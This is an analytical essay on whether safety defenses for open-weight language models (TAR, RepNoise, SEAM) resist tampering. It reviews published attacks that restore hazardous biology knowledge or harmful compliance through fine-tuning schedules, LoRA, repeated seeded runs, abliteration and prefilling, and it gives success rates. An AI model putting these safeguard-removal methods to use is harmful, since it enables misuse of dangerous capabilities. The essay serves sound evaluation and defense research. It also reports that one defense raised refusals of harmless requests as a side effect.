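The new schedule is inside the stated budget, because the preprint allowed any attack within its compute limits and the run was still 1,000 steps long. Qi and colleagues estimate that it took 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, the same as the TAR team's most similar attack and close to the 7.9 × 10¹⁷ calculated earlier from the number of tokens. The TAR team hadn't tried this schedule, so the case resembles the LoRA attack on Latch, except that Qi and colleagues designed the schedule specifically to exploit how TAR works, which the preprint doesn't rule out.

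They also found problems that don't involve an attacker. TAR is supposed to preserve harmless abilities, but the second version solved only 4.8% of a set of school math problems, down from 74.4% for the original model. Its score on programming problems fell from 54.7% to 21.1%, and it often answered basic biology questions with nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, 32.2% on one test, up from 22.2%. Damage like this complicates any claim of tamper resistance because, as Tamirisa and colleagues themselves point out, a model completely overwritten with noise would be highly resistant but useless.

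### Was the knowledge ever gone?

To test whether TAR had removed the knowledge, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on data that didn't cover the missing subject, as in the virology example for Latch. They used the retain set, which is text covering knowledge the defense is designed to preserve. The model regained most of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, both with the TAR team's code and with Qi and colleagues' own.

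The run lasted 1,000 steps and the preprint set no limit on data, so the result falsifies a worst-case reading of the stated claim. But it is stronger evidence against the explanation of how TAR works, because it suggests the knowledge was still in the weights.

That conclusion depends on the retain set being free of the relevant biology, and it is easy to make mistakes when sorting a large collection of text. The TAR team had to release a second version because many biology-related examples had got into the first version's retain data. If some had also remained in the set that Qi and colleagues used, the model could have relearned part of what it recovered.

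An experiment on the first version avoids this problem because it involved no training. The model scored about as well as guessing on the standard test. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the model's normal chat format, let it answer in full sentences, and had human graders and another AI model identify which option each answer matched. Accuracy rose above 45%. Since nobody had changed the weights, the model must already have had knowledge that the standard test missed.

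Prompting the model in its normal chat format isn't strictly a tampering attack, and TAR's threat model excludes attacks through prompts. But it's hardly an adversarial prompt either, because most people would use a chat model in that format. The result mainly shows that the safety score was wrong before any attack began. The second version didn't have this weakness, so the evidence of its hidden knowledge comes from fine-tuning.

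For RepNoise, the corresponding evidence is that harmful behavior returned after 100 harmless examples. This rules out complete removal of information, but Rosati and colleagues use "removing" more loosely, to mean reducing the statistical dependence between a model's representations and its outputs. They say a representation has no information only when that dependence is zero. In their own analysis, harmful and harmless texts remained distinguishable in the defended model's last layer. Their evidence therefore supported a reduction in information. That reduction may well have occurred, but it wasn't enough to make the harmful behavior hard to recover, which was the method's purpose.

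A defense can hold for the promised 1,000 or 5,000 steps by hiding knowledge well enough, without removing it. But if the knowledge remains, there is one less reason, for both defenses, to expect the results of a few dozen tests to carry over to attacks that nobody has run.

### The number of attempts

The reruns also show why it matters that neither paper limits the number of attempts. Such a limit would hardly matter if an attack always gave the same result. If the result depends on a random seed, an attacker can repeat the attack until it works. With a probability p that any single run succeeds, the probability of at least one success in n independent runs is

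P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one run in five succeeds, p is 0.2, and five runs give the attacker a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one success. Twenty runs give 99%. Much lower success rates also add up:

| Chance that one run succeeds | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

The one-in-five figure is only an illustration. One success in five runs shows that an attack can work but not how often, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%.

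Defenders can wrongly conclude that a defense holds if they run an attack only a few times. If an attack succeeds one time in five, a team has an 80% chance of seeing it fail in a single run, and a 33% chance of seeing it fail in all of five runs. At 95% confidence, five failures in five runs can't rule out a success rate as high as 45%. To show that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level, a team would need about 300 runs without a success, and that would cover only one combination of settings.

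A cap of 5,000 steps could apply to each run or to the attacker's total training. The TAR reruns fit within the cap either way, because five runs of 1,000 steps add up to exactly 5,000. Twenty such runs would exceed a cap on the total, though not a cap on each run. The preprint doesn't specify which cap it uses, and its argument from the cost of pretraining is easily compatible with both.

A defender could settle the matter by stating how many attempts an attacker gets, as Henderson and colleagues effectively did by giving each of their attackers 50 tries. But a low number would be hard to justify for a public model, because the attacker can keep a copy of the original weights, check each result against public test questions, and start again after every failure without anyone else knowing.

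### The verdict and the recommendations

Qi and colleagues conclude that RepNoise and TAR, in their current state, can't durably protect open-weight models against attackers who adapt to the defense. They say current approaches need to be much more robust "even in limited threat models", a stronger criticism than saying the defenses fail against unlimited attackers. In a summary on the conference website, they caution against relying too heavily on such methods for now.

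As early as their December 2024 preprint, Qi and colleagues acknowledged that these defenses may still make attacks take more effort in some cases, and that later versions might do better. They also say that they didn't study defenses that raise the average effort without improving the worst case. Their experiments give a rough idea of the increase. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average, and so about five times as much compute. An attacker who knows about the more reliable schedule for TAR wouldn't need even those extra runs.

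Most of Qi and colleagues' recommendations follow from what went wrong. They ask defenders to repeat every attack with several seeds and report the worst result, to use well-tested training software, and to design attacks specifically against their own defense. Before claiming to have removed knowledge, defenders should check whether a different prompt format or training on unrelated data brings it back. They should also test a wide range of ordinary abilities and other safety behavior, which would have revealed the damage to TAR's math and refusals.

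Qi and colleagues say that defenders who claim resistance to any fine-tuning have to explore all the relevant settings, including the learning rate, its schedule, the number of steps, the data, and whether the attacker uses LoRA. They admit that this is often a major challenge. If a defense can't hold up across that range, they recommend narrowing the claim to the situations in which it does.

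## Can a defense answer a break by narrowing its claim?

Defenders can answer a break by claiming less, as Qi and colleagues recommend. Tamirisa and colleagues revised the TAR paper in February 2025, about two months after that critique appeared, and cut the attacker's limit from "1,000 to 5,000 steps" to 500. The 1,000-step reruns that defeated TAR therefore refute the original claim but not the revised one. But in the TAR team's published tests, six of the 26 biology attacks restored more than half of the accuracy that TAR had removed, all within 500 steps. Whether the revised claim is true therefore depends on whether it is about the average attack or every attack.

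### What changed between the two versions

Tamirisa and colleagues posted the preprint on August 1, 2024, released their code and models on August 7, and had revised the text twice by mid-September. On October 14, they announced the second biology model in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). Qi and colleagues' critique followed in December. The revised TAR paper came out on February 10, 2025, and both papers appeared at ICLR that year.

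| | 2024 preprint | ICLR 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Example of the attacker's compute limit | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Abstract: attackers can't remove the safeguards even after | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Abstract: what the results show | Tamper resistance "is a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |
| Biology attacks tested | 28 (26 of 1,000 steps, two of 5,000) | 26, all of 500 steps |
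| Jailbreaks | Not mentioned in the threat model | Explicitly excluded |
| LoRA attacks | "currently not robust" | "varying robustness" |
| Average biology accuracy after the attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |

The 26 attacks in the ICLR version have the same settings as the preprint's 26 shorter attacks, except that they run for half as many steps. The team dropped only the two 5,000-step attacks. They kept both LoRA attacks, although TAR had failed against them.

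TAR's average rose, meaning it did worse, even though the attacks got shorter. The rise doesn't show that shorter attacks are more effective, because the team had also retrained the model and fixed a fault in the attack code. The rival methods' averages rose too, with RMU's going from 57.7% to 64.9%. TAR's lead over the next-best method was about 26 percentage points in both versions, so the revision barely affected the claim that TAR resists these attacks better than earlier methods.

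Excluding jailbreaks clarifies the claim more than it narrows it, since the preprint had already defined tampering as changing the weights. But the exclusion fits the biology safeguard better than the refusal safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues measure refusal by how often a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeds after fine-tuning, so prompts are part of the test even though attackers who rely on prompts are outside the threat model.

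In an appendix to the ICLR version, the team say they confirmed Qi and colleagues' finding that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data. They traced the problem to a training library that replaced their random seeds with a default one, so the original tests used only data orders that the team had already used while building TAR. After fixing this, they found that TAR's resistance varied at 1,000 steps but was consistent at 500 for nearly all the attacks, and they updated their main results accordingly.

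The note explains why the new results are for 500 steps, but gives no reason to think an attacker would stop there. The number of steps fell by 50% to 90%, yet the threat model still relies on the cost of pretraining, in the same words as before. That cost therefore can't determine the number of steps.

### Did the attacks succeed before step 500?

Qi and colleagues report accuracy for their reruns only at the end of 1,000 steps, so their results don't show when the model recovered. The TAR team's appendix has better evidence on timing. The team repeated one 1,000-step attack with five data orders and plotted the attacker's error on hazardous text. The error stayed high for about 500 steps in all five runs, then the runs diverged from one another, so the model probably recovered in the second half of that attack.

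This evidence is indirect because the plot shows error, not accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Tamirisa and colleagues note in the preprint that a large fall in error often, but not always, comes with recovery on the test.

The plot also covers only one attack, and its learning-rate schedule differs from the one in Qi and colleagues' most reliable attack. Theirs had a gentler start, so the plateau doesn't show how long their attack needs. The closest evidence comes from two of the TAR team's 500-step attacks, which also started gently but used a shorter, simpler schedule. Both left accuracy at 25%. This suggests that a gentle start alone isn't enough to defeat TAR in 500 steps, but Qi and colleagues' schedule might still work in that time.

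So there's no good evidence that the critics' reruns broke the revised claim. For other attacks, the TAR team's own results answer the question.

### Average case and worst case

TAR lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 28.1% before any attack, and the average after the 26 attacks was 35.2%. The individual results were much more spread out than that average suggests:

| Accuracy after the attack | Number of attacks | Kind of attack |
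|---|---|---|
| 24–30% | 18 | Full fine-tuning, with various data, batch sizes and optimizers |
| 43–44% | 2 | Full fine-tuning with one particular optimizer |
| 52–53% | 2 | Full fine-tuning with a learning rate that repeatedly falls and resets |
| 60–61% | 2 | Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate than in TAR's simulated attacks |
| 62–68% | 2 | LoRA |

The median is about 25.5%, roughly what guessing would score. No attack ended between 30% and 43%, so the average of 35.2% doesn't describe any single result. TAR either nearly stopped an attack or let it recover a large part of the knowledge. The most successful attack reached 68%, closing about 94% of the gap between 28.1% and the undefended score.

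TAR clearly succeeds if the claim is about average accuracy, because 35.2% is half the undefended score. The claim that most of these attacks fail also holds. A worst-case claim needs a maximum acceptable accuracy, which TAR doesn't state. With the 35% ceiling from the Latch example, eight of the 26 attacks would refute the claim, and with a 50% ceiling, six would. The claim would hold in TAR's own tests only with a ceiling of about 68%, which is hardly better than having no defense.

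Tamirisa and colleagues' formal definition, which requires high safety across a broad range of strong attacks, is closer to an average-case standard. But they write in their abstract that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards" even after hundreds of steps. Most readers would take this to mean that no attack of that length works, which the published results contradict. Cutting the limit to 500 steps addressed the variation at 1,000 steps but not this mismatch.

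Each of the 26 scores is an average of three runs with different seeds. Averaging makes little difference for the attacks that ended near 25%, because a much better run would have raised the average, but it could matter for the two at 43–44%. An average of 43% can come from three similar runs, or from one run at 70% and two at about 30%. In the second case, an attacker who kept the best of three attempts would have recovered nearly everything.

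*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives an example of how far averages and worst cases can diverge. It compares RepNoise with another defense, BECON, using a harmfulness score where lower is safer. At one learning rate, RepNoise scored 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 with three random seeds, while BECON scored 34.3, 33.1 and 32.9. The averages are almost equal (32.7 for RepNoise and 33.4 for BECON), but RepNoise's worst run was about 12 points worse than BECON's. The paper's main results used only the first seed, which made RepNoise look far safer than BECON.

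TAR's worst cases were less severe in the other two subjects the team tested. Without a defense, the model scored 47.8% on chemistry and 46.4% on cybersecurity. The strongest attacks on TAR reached 38% and 36%, a little over halfway from guessing to the undefended score. A claim that scores stay at or below 40% in the worst case would fit every average the team published for those subjects. The biology result isn't evidence that TAR fails completely everywhere, but the team ran fewer kinds of attack in the other two subjects because it lacked suitable data that TAR hadn't seen.

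### The dispute over LoRA

The LoRA results are the most damaging of the six because LoRA takes little compute and is widely used. An attacker could try it without knowing anything about TAR. On the harshest view, a defense that fails against the most common way of fine-tuning open-weight models has failed at its purpose, however well it does against the other 24 attacks.

LoRA had little effect on the average because it accounted for only two attacks. In the preprint, it was two out of 28. If both had restored accuracy all the way to 70.5%, the average would have been only about 3 points higher than if both had ended at 25%. In the ICLR version, using the rounded scores for individual attacks, the LoRA attacks average 65% and the other 24 average 32.2%. If w is the share of attacks that use LoRA, the overall average is:

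average accuracy = (1 − w) × 32.2% + w × 65%

Two of the 26 attacks used LoRA, so w is 7.7% and the average is 34.7%. (The published 35.2% is slightly higher, probably because of rounding.) If half of all attackers used LoRA, the average would be 48.6%. The share of LoRA attacks in the team's list reflects which settings they decided to vary and has no particular connection to what attackers do. The LoRA failure is therefore a problem for an average-case claim too, if the average is meant to describe real attackers.

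Defenders of TAR can reply that this is a gap in one trained model, not in the method. TAR trains against whatever attacks its designers choose, and in both versions of the paper, all the simulated attacks updated every weight. Mantas Mazeika, who developed TAR with Tamirisa and colleagues, described the method in a talk dated October 23, 2024 as adversarial training with a "training set" of attacks. Adding LoRA to that set is an obvious next step, and both versions suggest that future work could easily fix the problem.

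Mazeika also said that no earlier method had protected language models from a wide range of tampering attacks. That comparison is fair, but he didn't mention the step limit or the LoRA results, both of which the preprint had already acknowledged. A listener could easily have thought he was claiming more than the paper did.

### How far does patching help?

The main evidence that the team could fix the LoRA problem is their earlier patch, a simulated attack that trains on two kinds of data in sequence. They repeated the comparison with and without it for the ICLR version, and the benefit was smaller than in the preprint but still large:

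| Average biology accuracy after attack | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The two attacks of the patched type | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| All 26 attacks | 44.9% | 35.2% |

The defense also improved against attacks it wasn't patched for. Results on the two patched attacks improved by 29 points each, which accounts for only about 2.2 points of the 9.7-point drop in the overall average. Results on the other 24 attacks must have improved by about 8 points on average, which wouldn't happen if the defense had merely memorized the attacks it was trained against.

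However, the attack that the team patched TAR against was full fine-tuning, with an optimizer and learning rates already used in TAR's training. LoRA changes which parameters the attacker trains, so TAR's success against a new sequence of data is weak evidence that the same remedy would work against LoRA. The team trained a new biology model between the preprint and the ICLR paper, but used the same six simulated attacks, none of them LoRA. They may be right that a fix would be easy, but they hadn't tested it.

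The ICLR version attributes TAR's weaknesses to its sensitivity to the attacks used in training, naming unfamiliar learning-rate settings as well as LoRA. This supports both sides of the dispute. It suggests that training against LoRA would help TAR resist it, but also that TAR may fail against a method nobody has thought to include.

Extra protection may also make the model less useful. When the team gave tamper resistance four times as much weight in training, average accuracy after the attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but the model's score on general-knowledge questions also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%. The patching comparison includes only scores after attacks, so it doesn't show whether that patch also made the model less useful.

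Patching works much better before a release than after it because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out in both versions, a released model can't be "unreleased". The possibility of patching TAR is therefore a good reason to continue the research, but it is little help to a developer who has already released a TAR model.

### When is a narrower claim an honest correction?

A safeguard that resists every fine-tuning attack of up to 1,000 steps also resists every attack of up to 500 steps, but the reverse doesn't necessarily hold. If an attack succeeds only after 800 steps, the claim of resistance up to 1,000 steps is false, but the claim up to 500 may still be true. Defenders who discover this should say so, since they would otherwise have to keep defending a false claim or abandon one that may be true.

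The revision doesn't mean the earlier attack failed, though. Critics can only test the claim that exists at the time, and in 2024 the claim covered 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues' 1,000-step reruns were therefore within TAR's budget, but they don't refute the revised claim, which covers only 500 steps.

By this standard, much of the TAR revision is an honest correction. The team confirmed the critics' result, explained the fault in their own tests and weakened the abstract's claims. They also added a limitation missing from the preprint. When TAR keeps hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge ends up low too. The team considers this acceptable because they see keeping the model useful as the attacker's problem. But ordinary users then have to keep hazardous biology out of their own training data or risk damaging their model.

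The main weakness is that they explain the change only in the appendix. The threat model gives a limit of 500 steps without mentioning that it used to be higher. Rosati and colleagues also used an appendix to report their successful attack on RepNoise at a higher learning rate, but they didn't wait for outside critics to point it out. They say they left it out of the main results to show learning rates and amounts of data at which other methods succeeded. Early disclosure is better than a later correction, but someone who read only the main results of either paper would get too favorable a picture of at least one important limit.

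When a team chooses a limit after seeing where its defense fails, results at that limit partly describe what the team had already observed. The TAR team's plot shows resistance becoming unreliable after about 500 steps, and the new limit is 500. Even if that choice was reasonable, independent testers would have to run new 500-step attacks to find out whether the limit holds more generally.

Taken further, this kind of narrowing can make almost any defense look successful. If the TAR team had responded to their six worst biology results by excluding LoRA, low learning rates and learning rates that reset, the remaining 20 attacks would have averaged about 27%, with none above 44%. That claim would sound much stronger than the published one, even though the model would be the same. Tamirisa and colleagues instead published all six results and included them in the average.

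Even that hypothetical claim would be falsifiable, because someone could still find a successful attack of a kind it covers. A claim becomes unfalsifiable when whoever makes it can exclude any successful attack after the fact, or never says what would count as failure. Lowering the step limit does neither, and 500 is more precise than "1,000 to 5,000". The revision left the vaguer parts of TAR's claim unchanged. The attacker still has "reasonable" compute limits, with 500 steps only as an example, and the safeguard still has to keep safety "high" across a "broad range" of attacks. If six large recoveries in 26 attacks are compatible with success, a reader can't tell whether ten would be.

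An average-case claim can be precise. Before running the tests, the team could have promised that average accuracy over a fixed list of attacks would stay below 40%, and set a separate limit for the worst result. Their biology results would have met the 40% target for the average but failed any worst-case limit below about 68%. A developer could have seen both facts without working out which claim the abstract was making.

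## Does an attack of an excluded kind count as a break?

Defenders can narrow a claim by excluding a kind of attack, as the Latch team did with pruning, as well as by lowering a numerical limit. The claims in the revised TAR paper and in the paper on SEAM, a 2025 defense, cover only fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got harmful answers from models with each defense without fine-tuning them. These attacks don't contradict either paper's claims about fine-tuning, but anyone who downloads a defended model can use them.

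### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed SEAM to make a model fall apart under harmful fine-tuning. Write g_harm for the direction in which a change to the weights most quickly raises the model's error on harmful answers, and g_ord for the same thing on ordinary text. SEAM trains the model until these two directions oppose each other. An attacker's fine-tuning step moves the weights by −η · g_harm, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the error on ordinary text by

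−η · (g_harm · g_ord)

The product in brackets is negative when the directions oppose each other, so each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. An attack that takes no fine-tuning steps doesn't trigger this damage. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the weights and fine-tunes on harmful examples, with or without LoRA. They mention no other kind of attack when describing the attacker.

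Kuo and colleagues tried two other kinds. Abliteration suppresses an internal signal that the model's refusals depend on. Prefilling gives the model the opening words of a compliant answer to continue from. Their main tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta and three public sets of harmful requests, with another AI model judging whether each answer was harmful. Abliteration was by far the stronger attack:

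| Harmful answers, before → after abliteration | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% or 77% |

Prefilling did much less. On BeaverTails, it brought the undefended model to 20%, SEAM to 6% and TAR to 9%.

Two of the TAR entries have two values because Kuo and colleagues report different results in different places for what should be the same search. The gap on HarmBench matters for the conclusion, since 33% would mean that abliteration hardly worked and 77% that it worked well. The lower value is hard to reconcile with their report that five randomly chosen versions of the attack reach 52% on average, because a search through all the versions can't do worse than a search through five. The BeaverTails figure is the same in both places.

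The search favors the attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of abliteration on the 8-billion-parameter model and counted a request as a success if any version produced a harmful answer. Someone with the weights can make 96 attempts, but the figures for the unattacked models involve no search. The search also gives the judge 96 chances per request to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly marked only 0.3% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, it would report a success on 25% of the requests for which no version produced a harmful answer.

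Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that a full search may overstate the strength of a single attack, so they also used separate requests to pick one version and measured how well it worked alone. On BeaverTails, it got harmful answers from SEAM 58% of the time, so most of SEAM's failure doesn't depend on the search. With TAR, the single version reached 6%, about the same as no attack. TAR did worse on AdvBench, where one version raised harmful answers from 4% to 30%.

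Another reason for caution is that Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defenses, whereas Qi and colleagues attacked the released models. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, instead of the 64 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues used. Kuo and colleagues also trained SEAM on different data than Wang and colleagues did, and for 2,000 steps instead of 500. If these copies are weaker than the originals, the attack success rates are too high. The rates also depend on the underlying model. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 16% of the time on a small Llama model and 76% on a similarly small Gemma model from Google.

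A separate ICML 2026 paper, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, supports the general finding. It covers three open models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Harmful responses rose substantially both when attackers combined malicious instructions with prefilling and when they removed refusals from the model's internal representations.

### Inside the threat model, outside the claim

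Kuo and colleagues say that abliteration and prefilling lie within the open-weight threat model that these safeguards target, but Tamirisa and colleagues write that they focus "solely on fine-tuning adversaries" and not on jailbreaks. Both statements can be true, because Kuo and colleagues are describing what people can do with a released model, while Tamirisa and colleagues are limiting their own claim. Kuo and colleagues also acknowledge that the defenses' threat model assumes attackers have to introduce harmful capabilities by fine-tuning.

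The TAR paper's exclusion covers prefilling more clearly than abliteration. Prefilling works through the text given to the model, so it is close to the jailbreaks that Tamirisa and colleagues rule out. Abliteration, as Kuo and colleagues carried it out, changes the weights, so it is tampering by the TAR paper's definition, but not the form of tampering that the revised paper studies. It was within the 2024 preprint's broader budget but untested, like the LoRA attack on Latch. On BeaverTails, prefilling, which the revised paper clearly excludes, barely worked against TAR, while abliteration, whose status is unclear, did more damage.

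Attackers can also abliterate a model while it is running, without changing the stored weights, as Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) did in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. The TAR paper's definition of tampering excludes this attack but includes the one by Kuo and colleagues, even though both aim to suppress the same refusals. Hossain and colleagues define tampering more broadly and list abliteration with LoRA as a method that takes few resources.

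The SEAM paper is easier to misread. Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that SEAM creates "a no-win situation for adversaries". In context, they mean adversaries who fine-tune. Taken on its own, the phrase is false, because an attacker can win with abliteration. After Kuo and colleagues abliterated a SEAM model, it still scored 61.5% on a general-knowledge test, down from 63.0%, so it hadn't destroyed itself. This is also consistent with Wang and colleagues' explanation of how SEAM works, because if fine-tuning triggers the self-destruction, an attack without fine-tuning should get through.

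Still, an attack of an excluded kind can be evidence about the kind that a paper does cover. The abliterated SEAM model often complies with harmful requests and remains capable. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so in principle it could arrive at the same ones. A defender who claims that fine-tuning will fail therefore has to argue that no training run within the budget will find a usable harmful version of the model, because one is known to exist.

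### When does an exclusion matter for a release?

One possible rule is that a paper can exclude an attack without weakening its science, but a release decision can't rely on the defense if the excluded attack takes fewer resources than the permitted ones and is available to the same attacker. Abliteration seems to meet both conditions, since it needs no training and anyone who can fine-tune downloaded weights can also abliterate them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* uses similar reasoning to call resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

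However, attacks that avoid fine-tuning don't always take less computation. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried eleven attacks on models trained to forget hazardous biology. By their count, fine-tuning took 1 to 16 updates, although their list of settings includes some runs of 50. Automated searches for effective prompts took between 630 and 25,600 passes through the model. A prompt the team wrote by hand took someone's time to prepare but no computation.

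An attack that is easy to run also has to work. Che and colleagues tested 65 models built with eight unlearning methods, including TAR. On the best TAR model, the most effective prompt attack raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 28% to 29%, and the most effective tampering attack raised it to 36%. Anyone could run the excluded prompt attacks, but they achieved almost nothing. Across all eight methods, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed prompt attacks that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, fine-tuning still matched or beat them on 60 models. A paper on knowledge removal that tested fine-tuning but not prompts would therefore usually have left out the weaker attacks.

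The result of this test doesn't favor TAR, because the model was barely usable. It scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the undefended model. The five prompt attacks may also have missed hidden knowledge, as the standard test did with TAR's first biology model.

Excluding a kind of attack is riskier when the defense is trained refusal, which leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing that knowledge. That is a reasonable goal, but current unlearning methods don't achieve it. Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 percentage points of biology accuracy in models treated with each unlearning method that kept the model useful.

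The comparison of costs in the proposed rule also needs changing. An attacker will use whichever successful attack costs least, so

cost of misuse = min(C_permitted, C_excluded)

where each C is the cost of the cheapest attack of that sort that succeeds against the defended model. Suppose the Latch team improved their defense until no amount of fine-tuning could defeat it, but pruning still restored the model's accuracy for the price of 5,000 fine-tuning steps. C_permitted would be infinite, yet the developer would get only 5,000 steps' worth of protection. Pruning doesn't have to be cheap compared with fine-tuning an ordinary model. It only has to be affordable.

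Conversely, if an excluded attack needs more resources than any likely attacker has, excluding it does no harm, even if fine-tuning needs still more. A better rule is that an exclusion undermines the case for release when some excluded attack works, leaves the model useful, and is feasible for the attackers the developer is worried about. By that standard, abliteration is a serious problem for SEAM. This is less certain for TAR, because its results vary so much between benchmarks, models and numbers of attempts.

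The claim that exclusions don't harm the science holds only if authors state them explicitly. Readers of the TAR paper can at least see that jailbreaks are out of scope, but readers of the SEAM paper have to infer the exclusions from what Wang and colleagues don't mention.

### Defenses as components

Defenders can reply that no single method has to stop every kind of attack, because a developer can combine several. Kuo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They built a defense called ART, short for abliteration-resistant tuning, which rehearses abliteration during training much as TAR rehearses fine-tuning. They then added it to TAR and SEAM and attacked the results in both ways:

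| Defense | Fine-tuning succeeds | Abliteration succeeds | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

An attacker who can choose between the two methods should succeed at least as often as the last column shows. TAR lowers the success of fine-tuning by 26 points but lowers this attacker's success by only 16, because the attacker can use abliteration instead. ART alone lowers it by 22 points, and TAR and ART together lower it by 32, more than either does alone, as the reply predicts. SEAM with ART does slightly worse than ART alone.

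Kuo and colleagues used a different judge for this comparison than for their main tests, and abliteration's success rate against TAR on BeaverTails was 83%, up from 26%. The gaps between defenses are therefore more informative than the rates. Only 10% of the fine-tuning attack's 1,000 training examples were harmful, so a stronger attack might have raised the success rates in the first column.

Even the best combination let abliteration succeed two-thirds of the time, and Kuo and colleagues present ART as only an initial approach. They tested it mostly against the kind of attack simulated in its training, so it remains unclear whether ART shares the problem that TAR had with LoRA. ART can also make a model refuse too much. On a small Gemma model with no other defense, it cut abliteration's success from 93% to 49% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to TAR instead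 lowered those refusals from 13.5% to 5%, so the side effects of combining defenses are hard to predict from the effects of each one alone.

Agnihotri and colleagues got more encouraging results by combining safety measures during pretraining. They compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The most complete version was trained on filtered text, unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, labels marking harmful material, and examples of refusals. It still refused most of 50 harmful requests after abliteration. A version with only the filtering and rewriting refused more requests than any other before the attack, but answered many of them afterward.

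Their abliteration attack may have been weak, though. It had no effect on a Qwen model from Alibaba, while the search by Kuo and colleagues raised another Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 30% to 70%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also describes three models as vulnerable, including a safety-pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its attacks include malicious instructions and prefilling, which Agnihotri and colleagues didn't try.

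Treating defenses as components is a fair answer to the objection that the TAR paper should have covered abliteration, but it doesn't help a developer who releases a model with TAR alone. Developers who combine defenses need to test the finished model against combined attacks, since attackers can combine their methods too. On a SEAM model with 3 billion parameters, prefilling succeeded 20% of the time and abliteration 41%. When Kuo and colleagues used both at once, the combined attack succeeded 80% of the time.

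## How have other security fields settled the same question?

Cryptographers, safe testers and researchers who study image classifiers have different rules for whether an attack outside the stated limits counts as a break. Cryptographers count an attack as a break even if nobody could ever carry it out. A safe rated for less than an hour keeps its rating even if someone opens it in an hour. Image-classifier researchers let defenders set the limits, but disagree about whether any real attacker faces those limits.

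### Cryptography

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key. Anyone can attack any cipher by brute force, trying every possible key. AES-128, one version of the US government's favored cipher, has a 128-bit key, so brute force takes up to 2¹²⁸ tries, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Users expect that level of security from it.

In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier defines breaking a cipher as finding a weakness that an attacker can exploit with less work than brute force. If brute force takes 2¹²⁸ encryptions, an attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ is a break, even if it needs an unrealistic amount of storage. Such a break may be only a "certificational weakness", or evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised.

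Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, found the first such attack on the full AES-128. It still covers every key, but it sorts the keys into groups and reuses much of the calculation within each group. This takes about 2¹²⁶·¹ operations, so the saving is:

2¹²⁸ / 2¹²⁶·¹ = 2¹·⁹ ≈ 3.7

A billion machines, each testing a billion keys per second, would need about 11 trillion years to find the key by brute force and 3 trillion with the new attack. Bogdanov and colleagues themselves say the attack doesn't threaten the practical use of AES in any way. When The Register (2011), a technology news site, used "broken" in its headline, so many readers complained that it added a note explaining what cryptographers mean by the word. The article had already said there was no better cipher to switch to.

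In the slides for a talk on the attack, Bogdanov and colleagues suggested that people might want to rename AES-128 as AES-126. The new name would be accurate, since the attack takes 2¹²⁶·¹ operations, slightly more than 2¹²⁶. The TAR team made a similar correction when they cut their limit to 500 steps. AES lost a factor of four and TAR a factor of two to ten. But nobody could come close to breaking even AES-126, while someone who can rent a few GPUs can run 500 steps or 5,000.

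Cryptographers can apply a strict rule because of that margin. Schneier notes that most breaks start as attacks on simplified versions of a cipher, and that it may take years to extend them to the full one. An impractical break is therefore an early warning that may give users time to switch ciphers. Open-weight defenses have no such margin, because if researchers can run an attack in an experiment, other people usually can too.

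To apply the cryptographers' rule to open-weight models, we need an equivalent of brute force. One candidate is pretraining a new model, which no safeguard can prevent. By that standard, nearly every successful attack would be a break. A 1,000-step attack on TAR uses about a millionth of the compute of pretraining, which is a saving of about 20 bits, compared with two for the attack on AES. The 2,000-step attack on Latch would count as a break, and so would an attack of several hundred million steps.

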